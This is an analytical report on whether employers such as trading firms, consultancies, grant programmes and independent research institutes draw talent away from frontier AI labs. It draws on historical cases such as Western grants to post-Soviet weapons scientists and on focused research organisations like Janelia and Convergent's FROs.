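Management consultancies such as McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group and Bain sell advice to companies and governments. A new consultant might spend three months on a hospital's costs and the next three on a mining company's supply chain. This variety suits graduates who have done well at many things and don't know what they want to do, because they can put off the choice while earning a good salary at a firm that other employers recognise.

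*The Graduating Class of 2026* (Avila Edwards, Hsu and Mete, 2026) surveyed Harvard's graduating seniors. Among the 62% going straight into work, nearly a fifth were entering finance, 17% consulting and 15% technology, or about 12%, 11% and 9% of all respondents. At Princeton, The Daily Princetonian's *After Princeton* (2026) found 9.2% entering finance and 17.8% choosing graduate school or academia, up from 12.6% a year earlier.

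More than half of the Harvard graduates entering finance or consulting said that salary or prestige was their main reason, compared with 13% of other graduates. But none of the future consultants expected to earn more than $130,000 in their first year, while 31% of those entering finance and 58% of those entering technology did. An employer competing with AI labs therefore doesn't always need to match their salaries if it can offer some of consulting's prestige and freedom to change direction.

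In an earlier survey, The Harvard Crimson's *The Graduating Class of 2023* (2023), only 5% of graduates heading for consulting hoped to be in the same industry ten years later, compared with 37% of those heading for finance. Interviews in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Facing a Job Market Shaped by AI, Seniors Reevaluate Their Paths* suggest that many graduates who choose finance do so as a precaution rather than because they have always wanted to work in it.

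Consulting mostly delays a career decision. Someone who joins McKinsey at 22 might leave at 25 for a hospital, a startup or the business side of an AI company. Consulting probably draws few people away from capabilities work, because consultancies recruit from every subject and labs mainly want people with strong technical skills. But consultancies seem to be growing again. Davies, citing the Financial Times, says that the three largest firms have raised base pay for the first time since 2022, and that McKinsey aims to hire 12% more graduates this year than last.

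### Do finance and science want the same people?

Scientists and mathematicians helped create quantitative finance. The Harvard Crimson's *Blyth Super Collider* (2013) recounts how people with science and engineering doctorates built the models that banks and hedge funds used to price derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of the yen. Their careers show that some people can do either science or finance, but not that finance takes the best scientists.

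In *Innovating in Science and Engineering or “Cashing In” on Wall Street?* (2016), Pian Shu tested this with the records of people who earned bachelor's degrees from MIT between 1994 and 2012. She matched graduates to US patents to see who became an inventor. For the classes of 2006 to 2008, she also had survey data on what people did straight after college, covering 55% of those who had studied science or engineering.

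Finance and science recruited from the same courses. About 9% of science and engineering graduates went straight into finance, and among mathematics graduates the share was 24.5%. But finance tended to get those with lower grades. Among graduates with the same subject, year and background, those with grades one standard deviation higher were 28% more likely to become inventors and 44% less likely to enter finance. The pattern was about as strong for trading and quantitative analysis as for jobs such as investment banking.

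Shu found something similar outside MIT when she traced the careers of 462 top scorers in the Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates in North America. The Putnam Fellows, the five highest scorers each year, were less likely than the other top scorers to have ever worked in finance, even as interns.

She used the 2008 financial crisis to study what happens when finance jobs disappear, comparing students who were at different stages of their degrees that autumn. Those in their second year or beyond did not noticeably change their subjects or grades. First-year students became 3.6 percentage points less likely to specialise in management or economics and 3 points more likely to choose science or engineering.

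The students who switched had MIT admissions scores about a third of a standard deviation below their classmates'. Grades in science and engineering improved, mostly among students near the bottom. Shu can't fully separate the effect of losing finance jobs from that of the wider recession, which may have pushed students towards any degree that looked safe, but the strongest students responded least in either case.

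In 2008, a student who preferred research to trading usually had to accept much lower pay. Frontier labs now pay researchers as much as trading firms do, so trading firms may find it harder to attract the people who most want to do research. Shu's results also suggest that an employer hoping to change what people study has to reach them in their first year or earlier. Trading firms seem to have reached the same conclusion, though they now offer top mathematicians far more than anything in Shu's data.

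### Is it good for people to go into finance?

Economists have long suspected that finance pays some people more than their work is worth to society. Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl (2017), in *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent*, asked whether income tax could move talented people into more useful professions. To find out, they needed an estimate of how much each profession helps or harms everyone else. The following estimates, for the United States in 2005, come from a 2015 version of the paper by Lockwood and colleagues:

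| Profession | Share of national income earned | Effect on others, as a share of national income | Effect on others per dollar earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.3% | −1.4% | −$0.33 |
| Law | 2.1% | −0.2% | −$0.10 |
| Engineering | 3.9% | +0.6% | +$0.15 |
| Teaching | 3.2% | +7.3% | +$2.28 |
| Research | 1.8% | +16.7% | +$9.28 |

The figure for finance is an estimate of how much more investors pay fund managers to try to beat the market than they would pay for a fund that follows it. Lockwood and colleagues count all of this as waste because share and bond prices have become no better at predicting companies' earnings since 1960, even though the industry has grown enormously. That may be fair to fund managers, but it applies less to Jane Street, which trades mainly with its own money and doesn't depend on such fees.

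The figure for research is even less certain. It comes from what people would pay for the extra years of life that medical research has given them, and it assumes that all other research is worth nothing beyond what researchers earn. Lockwood and colleagues also give two lower estimates. One, based on studies of the returns to research and development, is 5.4% of national income, which would cut the benefit per dollar from $9.28 to $3. The other, based on the profits of companies near universities, is 2.7%, which would cut it to $1.50.

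For teaching, Lockwood and colleagues took the rise in earnings from an extra year of school, 10.5%, and subtracted teachers' pay. Their figures for law and engineering rest on a comparison of countries by Murphy and colleagues, in which the result for law was not statistically significant. They put consulting at zero because a field experiment suggested that consultants earn roughly what they add to their clients' profits. They call all these estimates highly uncertain and say they looked for results in studies mostly designed to measure something else.

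If the estimates are roughly right, a general income tax is a poor way to move skilled workers out of finance. Compared with no tax, the best tax schedule in the model would reduce finance's share of these workers only from 5.7% to 5.3%. A subsidy paid directly to researchers did more than 40 times as much good, though that depends heavily on how valuable research is. This supports subsidizing particular alternative jobs instead of taxing all high salaries.

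The table has no row for capabilities work, so a lab's staff would count as engineers or researchers, and drawing them into finance would be a mistake on these figures. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous would instead give capabilities work its own negative value. At the table's rate, a quant who earns $500,000 would cost other people about $165,000 a year. Moving that person from a lab to a trading firm would be worthwhile only if the lab job did more harm than that. People who see a real risk of catastrophe will think it easily does, but the move will seem a waste to those who expect AI to cure diseases.

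### High-Flyer and DeepSeek

The hedge fund High-Flyer drew people and computing power into trading, then used its resources to build a frontier AI company. Liang Wenfeng co-founded the fund in China in 2015 and used AI to predict markets. According to Fortune (2025), he began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021 as a side project, before the United States restricted their export to China. People who knew him thought the purchases were an odd hobby.

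High-Flyer apologised to investors for its losses during a turbulent period for Chinese shares, according to TechCentral's *Liang Wenfeng built DeepSeek in the shadow of a hedge fund rout* (2025). But it kept its deep-learning research branch, Fire-Flyer, which WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* identifies as the origin of DeepSeek.

In May 2023, the fund High-Flyer turned its AI work into a separate organisation called DeepSeek, to build human-level AI. A shortage of powerful chips was then holding back Chinese competitors. 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) describes how the fund recruited "obsessive" people by appealing to their curiosity. By January 2025, DeepSeek had a model that rivalled OpenAI's. In July 2026, Caproasia's *China AI Startup DeepSeek Billionaire Founder Liang Wenfeng* (2026) still described High-Flyer as DeepSeek's only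 investor.

High-Flyer's chips and profits probably mattered more to DeepSeek than the fund's own traders did, since DeepSeek could hire new researchers. Someone who counted only the people High-Flyer kept out of AI companies would have missed this, and might have called the fund a success until 2023. Liang might have gone into AI without a hedge fund, but he would have needed outside investors, who might have wanted a product sooner.

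Western trading firms now have some of the same resources. Butcher's *Millennium & Point72 adding data centre expertise* (2026) lists Jump Trading, Qube, XTX and Jane Street among those with data centres for their own use. McMurray's *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked* reports that trading firms train their own language models, and that Optiver and Hudson River Trading are building AI labs. These models are meant for trading, and a firm that earns $10 billion in a quarter has good reason to keep using its chips for that. But an owner who became as interested in general AI as Liang did could redirect the chips without asking a university, a government or an outside investor. Consultancies and insurance companies can also lose their best people to AI labs, but they are much less likely to have the computing power to become labs themselves.

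## Civilian grants for Soviet weapons scientists

In the 1990s, Western governments began paying former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research, hoping to keep them from selling their skills to countries that wanted nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Diverting the scientists was the purpose of the grants, whereas trading firms keep people out of AI labs only as a side effect of hiring them. The effort ran in Russia for about twenty years and is the best-documented attempt to keep experts away from dangerous work by offering them other work.

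### An employer that could no longer pay

The Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, and Russia could not support the enormous scientific workforce it inherited. State funding for science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, a summary of a 2004 lecture. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* (Gerber and Ball, 2008) cites reports of hunger strikes and suicides among scientists. By 1999, Russia had about half as many researchers as in Soviet times.

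American weapons scientists had worked with some of their Soviet counterparts on a joint experiment in 1988, and they were alarmed by reports of conditions at the Russian institutes. *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (Alessi and Lehman, 1998) describes the fear that bomb designers would leave in large numbers to work for any government that could pay them. In November 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia signed an agreement to create the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow.

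The centre took another sixteen months to open. Translating the agreement into all the EU's official languages had delayed the signing, and by the time it was signed, the Russian parliament was in open conflict with President Boris Yeltsin and refused to consider cooperation with the West. Yeltsin's government approved the centre after the conflict ended in late 1993, but parliament never did.

### How the money reached scientists

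The United States contributed $25 million from its 1992 budget, and Japan and the EU gave somewhat less. Norway and South Korea later joined as funders. Russia provided the offices and support staff, and kept paying for the scientists' housing and health benefits.

The nuclear weapons institute at Sarov might submit a proposal with several other institutes. The proposal listed each participating scientist's name, specialty and experience. A Russian government agency had to approve it first. The centre then checked the quality of the science and the number of weapons scientists on the team, and sent the proposal to the member governments.

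In Washington, advisers from the national laboratories judged the science, several departments judged whether the project fitted US policy, and a separate review checked whether the results could be used in weapons. The United States paid for a whole project only if most of the team had worked on weapons of mass destruction. The centre's board, which usually met three times a year, made the final decision by consensus.

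The centre paid salaries directly into the scientists' bank accounts, tax-free and with no deduction for their institutes. An average project received about $320,000 and lasted 30 months. By mid-1998 the centre had supported 21,000 people at nearly 300 institutes. By the end of 2007, according to Gerber and Ball, it had committed $785.2 million to projects with 69,218 participants, or about $11,300 per person.

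Russia's economy had recovered by then, and its government was spending more on science. *Containing Russia's Nuclear Firebirds*, a history of the centre by its first director, Schweitzer, reprints President Dmitry Medvedev's decree of August 2010 and the diplomatic note that announced Russia's withdrawal. The centre moved to Kazakhstan in 2015. The centre reports that it paid about $3.5 million in grants to 1,129 scientists the following year.

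Russia has since accused the ISTC of helping to develop biological weapons. The centre denies this in its *Fact Sheet* and says Russian officials had approved the biological projects that Russia now condemns.

### What scientists said about working abroad

In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) examined whether Western grants made scientists less willing to work for hostile governments. Between November 2002 and January 2003, interviewers questioned 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes. The centre supplied lists of people it had funded and people it had turned down, and the interviewers chose others at random from staff records. Half of the respondents had received a Western grant, 12% had applied without success and 38% had never applied.

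Overall, 21% of respondents said they would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. The share was 12% among people who had received Western grants and 25% among those who had not. The survey oversampled grant recipients and used weights to correct for this. Recipients of Western grants were also less willing to go than people who had received only Russian ones.

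If the grants caused the whole difference, 13 fewer scientists would have considered such a move for every 100 who received one. At $11,300 per participant, that is about $87,000 for each person who changed their mind. That would be a low price for preventing an actual defection, but saying one would consider a job is very different from taking it. The question was also about working in one of these countries, not necessarily on weapons.

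The comparison may exaggerate what the grants achieved. Scientists with good contacts in the West were probably more likely to win a grant and less tempted by North Korea in the first place. Rejected applicants would make a better comparison group, but there were only about 70 of them, and the 25% figure combines them with people who had never applied. Interviewers also told respondents that the survey would help evaluate Western aid, so a scientist who hoped for another grant had a reason to give a reassuring answer, even with a promise of confidentiality.

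The survey also missed some of the people who mattered most. Interviewers had to replace 130 of the scientists first selected who were working abroad or somewhere distant, and another 83 who had left their institutes. The Ministry of Atomic Energy refused access to its institutes, so the survey left out the main nuclear weapons designers. In 2004 the researchers reached 600 scientists at eleven closed biological institutes, but only by using the institutes' own employees as interviewers, and their 2008 paper leaves out those answers. Among the scientists in the main survey, those who had done weapons-related research were no more or less willing to go than the rest.

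The scientists' actual behavior looks less alarming than what some said they might do. Schweitzer wrote in *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. Close to 10,000 Russian scientists and engineers moved to the United States in the 1990s, according to census estimates cited in Ganguli's *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge* (2014).

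But a few defections could have done great harm. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warned that "one or two" people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, could cause damage. The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) discusses a man who had spent three decades at a leading Soviet weapons institute and denied helping Iran's nuclear programme. Scientists could also pass on knowledge without leaving home. Parrish and Robinson (2000) report that in 1998 the Russian government closed a training programme for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg.

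Nobody knows how many weapons scientists would have gone to such countries without the grants. Alessi and Lehman, who supported the centre, called it a safety valve and conceded that "some people have their price".

### What $500 did for a research career

Better evidence comes from a programme for scientists who mostly did basic research. In December 1992 the financier George Soros promised $100 million to support science in the former Soviet Union. His International Science Foundation began with emergency grants of $500, which was about a year's salary for many scientists. It announced and paid the grants within four months. To move so fast, it used a simple rule that applicants needed at least three papers in recognised journals since 1988.

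Ganguli (2017), in *Saving Soviet Science*, used that rule to measure the grants' effect. Imagine two physicists who each published two papers in 1992. One had published an earlier paper in 1988, so she qualified. The other had published hers in 1987, so she did not. Since the two are otherwise much alike, a later difference between their careers probably comes from the grant. The figures below are from an earlier version of the study, Ganguli (2011):

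| | Just missed the cut-off | Just qualified | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of scientists | 386 | 543 | – |
| Received a grant | 11% | 26% | 14.8 points |
| Published anything in 1998–2002 | 49.5% | 55.4% | 5.9 points |
| Average papers in 1994–97 | 1.65 | 1.97 | 0.32 |

The differences in the last two rows are small because most people who qualified didn't get a grant, and many never applied. Some people who missed the cut-off appear as recipients, probably because of errors in matching names. Crossing the cut-off raised the share with grants by only 14.8 percentage points. If those extra grants account for the whole 5.9-point difference in the share still publishing, each grant raised a scientist's chance of staying in research by 5.9 ÷ 0.148, or about 40 percentage points.

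Ganguli's main estimate, which also uses 2,602 scientists further from the cut-off, is that a grant raised the chance of staying in research by 41 percentage points. The margin of error is wide, from about 7 to 74 points. At $500 a grant, each additional scientist kept in research cost roughly $1,200. Grants also led to about 4.8 more papers per recipient between 1994 and 2002, compared with 3.5 for those who just missed the cut-off. *History Offers Way Forward for Ukrainian Scientific System* (Ganguli, Rose and colleagues, 2023), an article for general readers, recommends similar support for scientists in Ukraine.

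The effect on careers depended on scientists' other options. Outside Moscow, a grant made them much more likely to stay in research. In Moscow, where there were better-paid jobs outside science and more foreign funders, Ganguli found no clear effect. Among Moscow scientists who stayed in research, grant recipients seemed less likely to emigrate. But the estimated fall of 32 percentage points is too large to take literally, because only about 10% of the scientists who just missed the cut-off emigrated.

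The foundation's second kind of grant, which gave $1,000 to the research teams of the most highly rated applicants, had the opposite effect on emigration. Ganguli matched the leaders of these teams with similar scientists who had just missed out, and found that the leaders published more but were 5.7 percentage points more likely to emigrate. She suggests that staying productive kept open the possibility of a job abroad.

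The cut-off makes this study better evidence of cause and effect than the survey, but it covers scientists who published openly, not those who designed warheads in secret. It also counts anyone without a paper in the database as having left science, and its results apply best to scientists with only about three papers in six years. Ganguli found in *Who Leaves and Who Stays* that emigrants tended to be younger and more productive than those who remained, so the scientists foreign employers most wanted may have responded differently.

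Another difficulty in applying the result to weapons scientists is that keeping them in research may preserve dangerous skills as well as help science. A biologist who stays in research instead of going into trade is a success for science, but a grant that keeps a weapons designer in research may also maintain skills that would have faded if the designer had become a handyman.

### Money that also kept weapons institutes going

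In 1995 the General Accounting Office, which investigates government spending for the US Congress, gave the centre a generally favourable review. But according to the National Academies, it also found that the grants often paid for only part of a scientist's time and that most recipients still worked for weapons institutes. They could therefore continue weapons research alongside their civilian work.

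The agency, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office, was much harsher about a separate programme that the US Energy Department had run since 1994. According to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, the department said it had engaged more than 16,770 scientists, but that total included people with no weapons experience. Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian weapons institutes told the investigators that the programme helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008) reports that the investigators called this contrary to the programme's original purpose and found that the department had no plan for ending it.

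Arnaudo writes in *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program* that some institutes that received American money also supplied technology and expertise for the nuclear power plant Russia was building at Bushehr in Iran. The United States suspected Iran of using the plant as cover for a weapons programme, which Iran denied. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, told the Associated Press that by supporting weapons institutes, the Moscow centre had probably undone whatever good it did (Lincoln Daily News, 2011).

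The centre's defenders replied, reasonably, that its main aim was to stop weapons knowledge from spreading, and that a designer who still worked part-time for Russia was much less worrying than one who worked for North Korea. Russia already had thousands of nuclear weapons, so some extra work on them changed little. Adriaan van der Meer, who then ran the centre, also credited it with creating a civilian research community almost from scratch in a country where most scientists had worked in military laboratories. In Ball and Gerber's survey, 61% of respondents said that Western grants and contracts had encouraged more non-military work.

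This defence is stronger for the early 1990s than for 2007, when laboratory officials told the investigators there was little danger of scientists moving to hostile countries. They said the grants had instead stopped people from emigrating to the United States and other rich countries, so by then Western governments may have been paying mainly to keep Russian scientists from joining Western employers.

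### How AI researchers differ

The centre had supported 21,000 people by 1998, which is similar to the number of AI researchers who worked in US industry in the decade to 2021 (about 18,000). But the weapons scientists were easier to identify, because they worked at known institutes and their own government could confirm what they had done there. An outside funder can't easily tell which of a frontier lab's employees make its models more powerful.

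The larger difference is money. Soros could offer a scientist a year's pay for $500, so 26,000 of these grants cost about $13 million. Anthropic pays mid-level engineers about $540,000 a year, and 26,000 grants of that size would cost $14 billion. Foreign sources also paid for about half of Russia's basic research in 1995, according to an estimate cited by Dezhina, who studies Russian science. No charity could pay for a comparable share of AI research.

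The scientists in Moscow had other ways to make a living, and the grants had no clear effect on whether they stayed in research. AI researchers are in an even stronger position, so money alone would probably do little to draw them into other work.

Weapons scientists had other reasons to refuse a hostile government. Most of the Russians surveyed favoured controls on weapons researchers working abroad, and Ball reported that they felt a strong duty to their country. By contrast, a job at a frontier lab is legal and, in most circles, prestigious. The Russian government also helped the grants reach its scientists, at least until 2010. The equivalent in AI would be OpenAI nominating its own researchers for grants to work elsewhere.

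Some of the centre's methods would still be useful. It asked for each person's name and experience, and American reviewers checked how many members of a team had worked on weapons. A programme for AI could limit its places to people who have trained large models or who hold an offer from a lab. Otherwise it could repeat the Energy Department's mistake of counting people who were never going to do the dangerous work.

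A similar grant programme for AI researchers would need to be stricter than the centre about second jobs. The centre could still keep scientists away from Iran if they worked part-time on weapons in Russia, but part-time work at a frontier lab is still capabilities work. More than a tenth of academic AI researchers already have a second job, so a grant that allowed them to work part-time at a lab might change very little.

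The emigration of the Soros team leaders points to another risk: a fellowship that gives an AI researcher assistants, compute and time to publish may also make that person more attractive to the labs.

The Soviet grants may be most relevant if the AI industry crashes. If investors lost confidence and several labs cut staff at once, some researchers would need work and have fewer offers. The Soros foundation paid scientists within four months because it had an easy-to-check rule, while the Moscow centre did not open until sixteen months after the agreement was signed. A funder that wanted to recruit laid-off AI researchers would need its money and rules ready beforehand. It would also have to decide whether to pay them to continue AI research, which would keep their skills current for the next boom, or to help them move into something else.

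## Research institutes outside universities

An AI researcher who lost a job in a crash, or who wanted to leave, might prefer a post at a research institute to a one-off grant. Institutes outside universities can offer a steady salary, expensive equipment and engineers to build tools that aren't for sale. Their scientists don't have to teach, and many spend little time applying for grants. These benefits are scarcer at universities, but AI labs offer nearly all of them, usually with higher pay.

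### The price of freedom

An institute that pays less than a company has to hope that scientists will accept lower pay in return for the freedom to choose their research. This trade-off is hard to measure because the best scientists tend to get offers with both high pay and that freedom. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern asked biologists about all the job offers they had received, including those they had turned down, which let him compare offers made to the same person.

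Across all the biologists in Stern's sample, jobs with more scientific freedom did not pay less. But among offers to the same biologist, those from employers that let scientists publish and follow their own interests were roughly a fifth lower. The sample was small, and AI researchers may value freedom differently from biologists. The result is also an average. Some people would take a much larger pay cut, and a small institute needs only a few dozen of them.

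Freedom may also make scientists more productive. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, pays the salaries and research costs of leading biologists who stay at their universities. It commits to supporting them for several years, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) more often pay for a project the scientist has described in advance.

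*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 HHMI investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied mainly on NIH grants. After weighting the groups to make them more alike, the study estimated that HHMI support increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. HHMI investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work, as one might expect if they took more risks.

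The Howard Hughes Medical Institute chooses people it expects to do brilliantly, and the study's weighting can't fully remove that advantage. The institute also tends to give more money than an NIH grant, so some of the gain may come from the money rather than the freedom. The study is good evidence that generous long-term funding produces better biology, but it provides little evidence about whether such funding would keep people out of AI labs, because everyone studied already had a university post.

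### Janelia, a permanent institute

In 2006 HHMI opened a campus, Janelia, in Virginia, at a cost of about $500 million. One of its models was Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, which at its height employed about 1,200 people with doctorates, according to 爱范儿. Janelia's group leaders run small teams and often do experiments themselves. HHMI pays for the research, and staff engineers build instruments and software. Group leaders don't get tenure and have to pass a review every few years.

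Janelia has hired people with unusual careers, such as Eric Betzig, who left Bell Labs in the 1990s and spent years at his father's machine-tool company. He and a friend, Harald Hess, later built a new kind of microscope in Hess's living room. A university might have hesitated over the long gap in Betzig's publications, but Janelia made him a group leader, and in 2014 he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Many engineers at frontier labs have a similar gap because their employers keep their work secret. An institute that ignores publication records could hire people whom a university would struggle to assess.

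Janelia's scientists also have skills that AI companies want. Viren Jain ran a group there before he joined Google, where he has led work on mapping brains with AI. That isn't capabilities work, but someone who can train models on brain images could learn to train other models. Janelia itself is doing more with AI. In 2024 HHMI announced that it would spend $500 million over ten years on AI for biology, centred at Janelia.

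The Arc Institute in California is even closer to the AI industry. It started in 2021 with $650 million and gives its lead scientists renewable eight-year funding. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the most senior people in capabilities work, spent a few months of his 2024 leave of absence working on Arc's Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. He then returned to OpenAI.

Private research institutes can close even after large funding commitments. The Pharma Letter's *Arena BioWorks closes less than two years after $500m launch* (2025) reports that investors dissolved the Boston biomedical institute because of weak funding and uncertain government policy. A scientist who left a secure university post to join it would have needed a new job within two years.

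### How a focused research organisation works

A focused research organisation (FRO) is a nonprofit team, run like a startup, that is meant to spend a few years building one scientific tool or dataset and then close. Adam Marblestone helped develop the idea at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a group that included the doctoral students Andrew Payne and Sam Rodriques, according to MIT Media Lab's *Former MIT researchers advance a new model for innovation*. Marblestone later worked at Google DeepMind. In 2021 he and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, a nonprofit that launches FROs.

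A proposal begins with something that many scientists need but nobody has a good reason to build, since it may take too much engineering for a university laboratory and offer too little profit for a company. Convergent helps the founders plan the work, set a budget and find donors. Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues (2025), in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, describe a typical FRO as having 10 to 30 full-time staff, a budget of $20 million to $50 million and three to seven years to do its work. They try to secure most of the money at the start, because raising more halfway through is difficult.

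After launch, the team works through technical milestones. Convergent at first set fixed targets years in advance, as US defence research agencies do, but found that science rarely goes to schedule. Teams now keep a long-term goal and revise their short-term targets several times a year. At agreed points they also decide whether to continue. When an FRO ends, a foundation, government body or company may take over what it has built. Staff can move with the technology or look for other jobs.

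Marblestone and colleagues say they have had little trouble attracting talent. Their recruits include former heads of university departments and co-founders of corporate research laboratories. But they admit that FROs must work hard to compete with technology companies for some highly paid roles. An FRO with $35 million, 20 staff and five years can spend $350,000 per employee each year, including equipment and premises. A mid-level engineer at Anthropic earns about $540,000 and, even after accepting Stern's discount of a fifth, would cost the FRO $432,000 in pay. The FRO could afford that for one or two people but not for a whole team.

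### What became of Forest Neurotech

Sumner Norman, Tyson Aflalo and Will Biederman founded Forest Neurotech, one of Convergent's FROs, in 2023 to observe and alter brain activity with ultrasound. The company database Employbl lists 10 to 50 employees and $14 million in grants, with Eric Schmidt and the hedge fund founder Ken Griffin among the donors. Forest saved months of work by using another company's ultrasound chip, and then became the first group to image human brain activity with ultrasound from a chip.

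Norman began to think that a startup could take the technology further. In about September 2024, a journalist put him in touch with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had long been interested in connecting brains to computers. Norman and Aflalo went on to co-found Merge Labs with Altman, two technology entrepreneurs and a Caltech professor, as the same journalist describes in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. By January 2026, Merge had a couple of dozen employees and $252 million, 18 times Forest's listed funding.

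OpenAI, one of the investors, said in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that it would work with Merge on AI models for science. Merge hasn't done capabilities work so far, and Norman and Aflalo probably wouldn't have trained language models even if Forest had never existed. Convergent can count a startup that carries on an FRO's work as a success. But a donor who had funded Forest to keep scientists away from the AI industry would have seen two of its three founders start a company with the head of OpenAI.

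### New public money

Charities paid for most of the early FROs, but governments have begun to copy the model. In December 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) asked for advice on a programme of independent research teams called Tech Labs. Officials said it would not be limited to "very established scientists", according to the American Institute of Physics. In May 2026 the NSF renamed the programme X-Labs and announced $1.5 billion for it over ten years.

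Teams first get up to $1.5 million and nine months to plan. Those selected next receive $10 million to $50 million a year for two or three years, and their senior staff must work on the project full-time, according to R&D World's *NSF’s $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*. Second jobs could weaken a grant programme for AI researchers, and this rule would prevent them. In December 2026 the NSF said it intended to select seven teams to plan new scientific instruments. One comes from Convergent and another from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so universities will get some of the money. Few of these teams will be able to hire on a large scale before autumn 2027.

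An average of $150 million a year would support three teams at the maximum rate or fifteen at the minimum. If each employee costs as much as one at the FRO in the earlier example, X-Labs would pay for about 430 jobs at a time.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) also funds FROs. ARIA and Convergent received nearly 100 applications for a six-month residency and accepted five founding teams. In April 2026 they launched two organisations, Meridial, which will map connections in living brains, and Echo Labs, which will study ecosystems. BriefGlance's *UK Unveils New Frontier for Science with ARIA-Backed Research Hubs* (2026) puts ARIA's contribution at £21 million for both. One idea in the residency was to build hardware that could help govern AI. That might have attracted chip designers or AI engineers, but neither new organisation is building it.

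Some scientists fear that X-Labs will take money from universities. Physics World reports criticism that the NSF could cut the budgets of its existing research divisions by up to 30% to pay for the programme. Daniel Correa replies in *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, that the money comes from the technology division's own budget and that X-Labs accounts for only about 2% of the NSF's research spending. If the critics are right, X-Labs could push some young scientists out of university research while giving jobs to others.

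Pierre Azoulay, who co-wrote the study of HHMI investigators, is also sceptical, although that study favoured long-term funding. In an essay in *Science*, summarised by Pacheco-Torgal (2026), he accepts that grants are bureaucratic and waste scientists' time, but thinks independent institutes may develop their own hierarchies and give a few people too much power. A scientist with a grant can often take it to another university, while a scientist who falls out with an institute's head may have to leave the project behind. For someone deciding whether to leave an AI lab, that could make an institute feel less free than it sounds.

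### How many people institutes could draw away

Convergent has raised almost $400 million and launched about a dozen FROs. With 10 to 30 staff each, they would employ between 120 and 360 people. The 430 possible jobs at X-Labs would bring the total to between 550 and 790. Janelia and Arc add several hundred jobs, but most of their staff are biologists. By comparison, the data company Zeki tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies.

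If one in ten people in those 550 to 790 jobs would otherwise have done capabilities work, the institutes would draw away 55 to 79 people, or fewer than 0.4% of the staff that Zeki tracked, before counting any replacements the labs hired. The one-in-ten share is a guess, and it may be too high for teams that study microbes or the ocean. An institute could still matter if it recruited a few exceptional people.

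The FRO model has some room to grow. Marblestone and colleagues estimate that science has 100 to 200 gaps that would suit an FRO. Filling all of them would create between 1,000 and 6,000 temporary jobs and cost $2 billion to $10 billion. Anthropic raised more than $60 billion in one funding round. Money for science is harder to raise, but a government or a few very rich donors could afford the full cost.

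To draw more people away from AI, funders would have to choose projects that need their skills. A telescope that maps dark matter needs people to write image-processing software, and a brain map needs people who can train models to trace neurons. Both jobs could suit someone from an AI lab. Funding jobs for ocean chemists is useful for other reasons, but would probably draw few people away from AI, because the labs are not trying to hire many ocean chemists.

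### Institutes that work on AI

Many of the projects that would suit AI researchers also use or support AI. Marblestone and colleagues describe nine FROs in detail, and mention AI or machine learning in three of the descriptions. E11 Bio uses machine learning to reconstruct brain circuits. EvE Bio publishes data on how drugs interact with human proteins, partly to help AI find new drugs. Lean FRO develops software that checks mathematical proofs.

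Lean FRO has the clearest connection to capabilities work. Its software helped Google DeepMind's AI reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and, a year later, a model from the AI company Harmonic reach gold. A proof checker can automatically check whether an answer is correct, so labs can use it to reward a model during reinforcement learning. It can also help programmers prove that software is secure. An engineer who leaves a lab for Lean FRO no longer trains frontier models, but may improve a tool that every lab can use for free.

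Sam Rodriques, one of the students who helped develop the FRO idea, later founded FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI systems to do scientific research. By contrast, Andrew Payne leads E11 Bio. Convergent Research's *About us* lists Harmonic and the OpenAI Foundation among its donors, alongside charities concerned about the dangers of AI.

Governments may push institutes further towards AI. In September 2026 the NSF invited X-Labs proposals on AI for physical systems. The White House's AI plan also recommends long-term agreements with FROs to speed up AI innovation. A funder that wants less capabilities work can't assume that a public programme for independent science has the same aim, so it would need its own rules about what a team may build. Convergent already screens projects for other dangers. It says in *Get involved* that it has turned down three or four possible FROs because of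 their risks to society.

### The AlphaFold team

The team behind AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein structures, worked for a company, Google DeepMind, but had much of what a research institute offers, including a single scientific goal and secure salaries. It also had more compute than a charity could afford. Work began in 2018, and in 2024 John Jumper and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold2.

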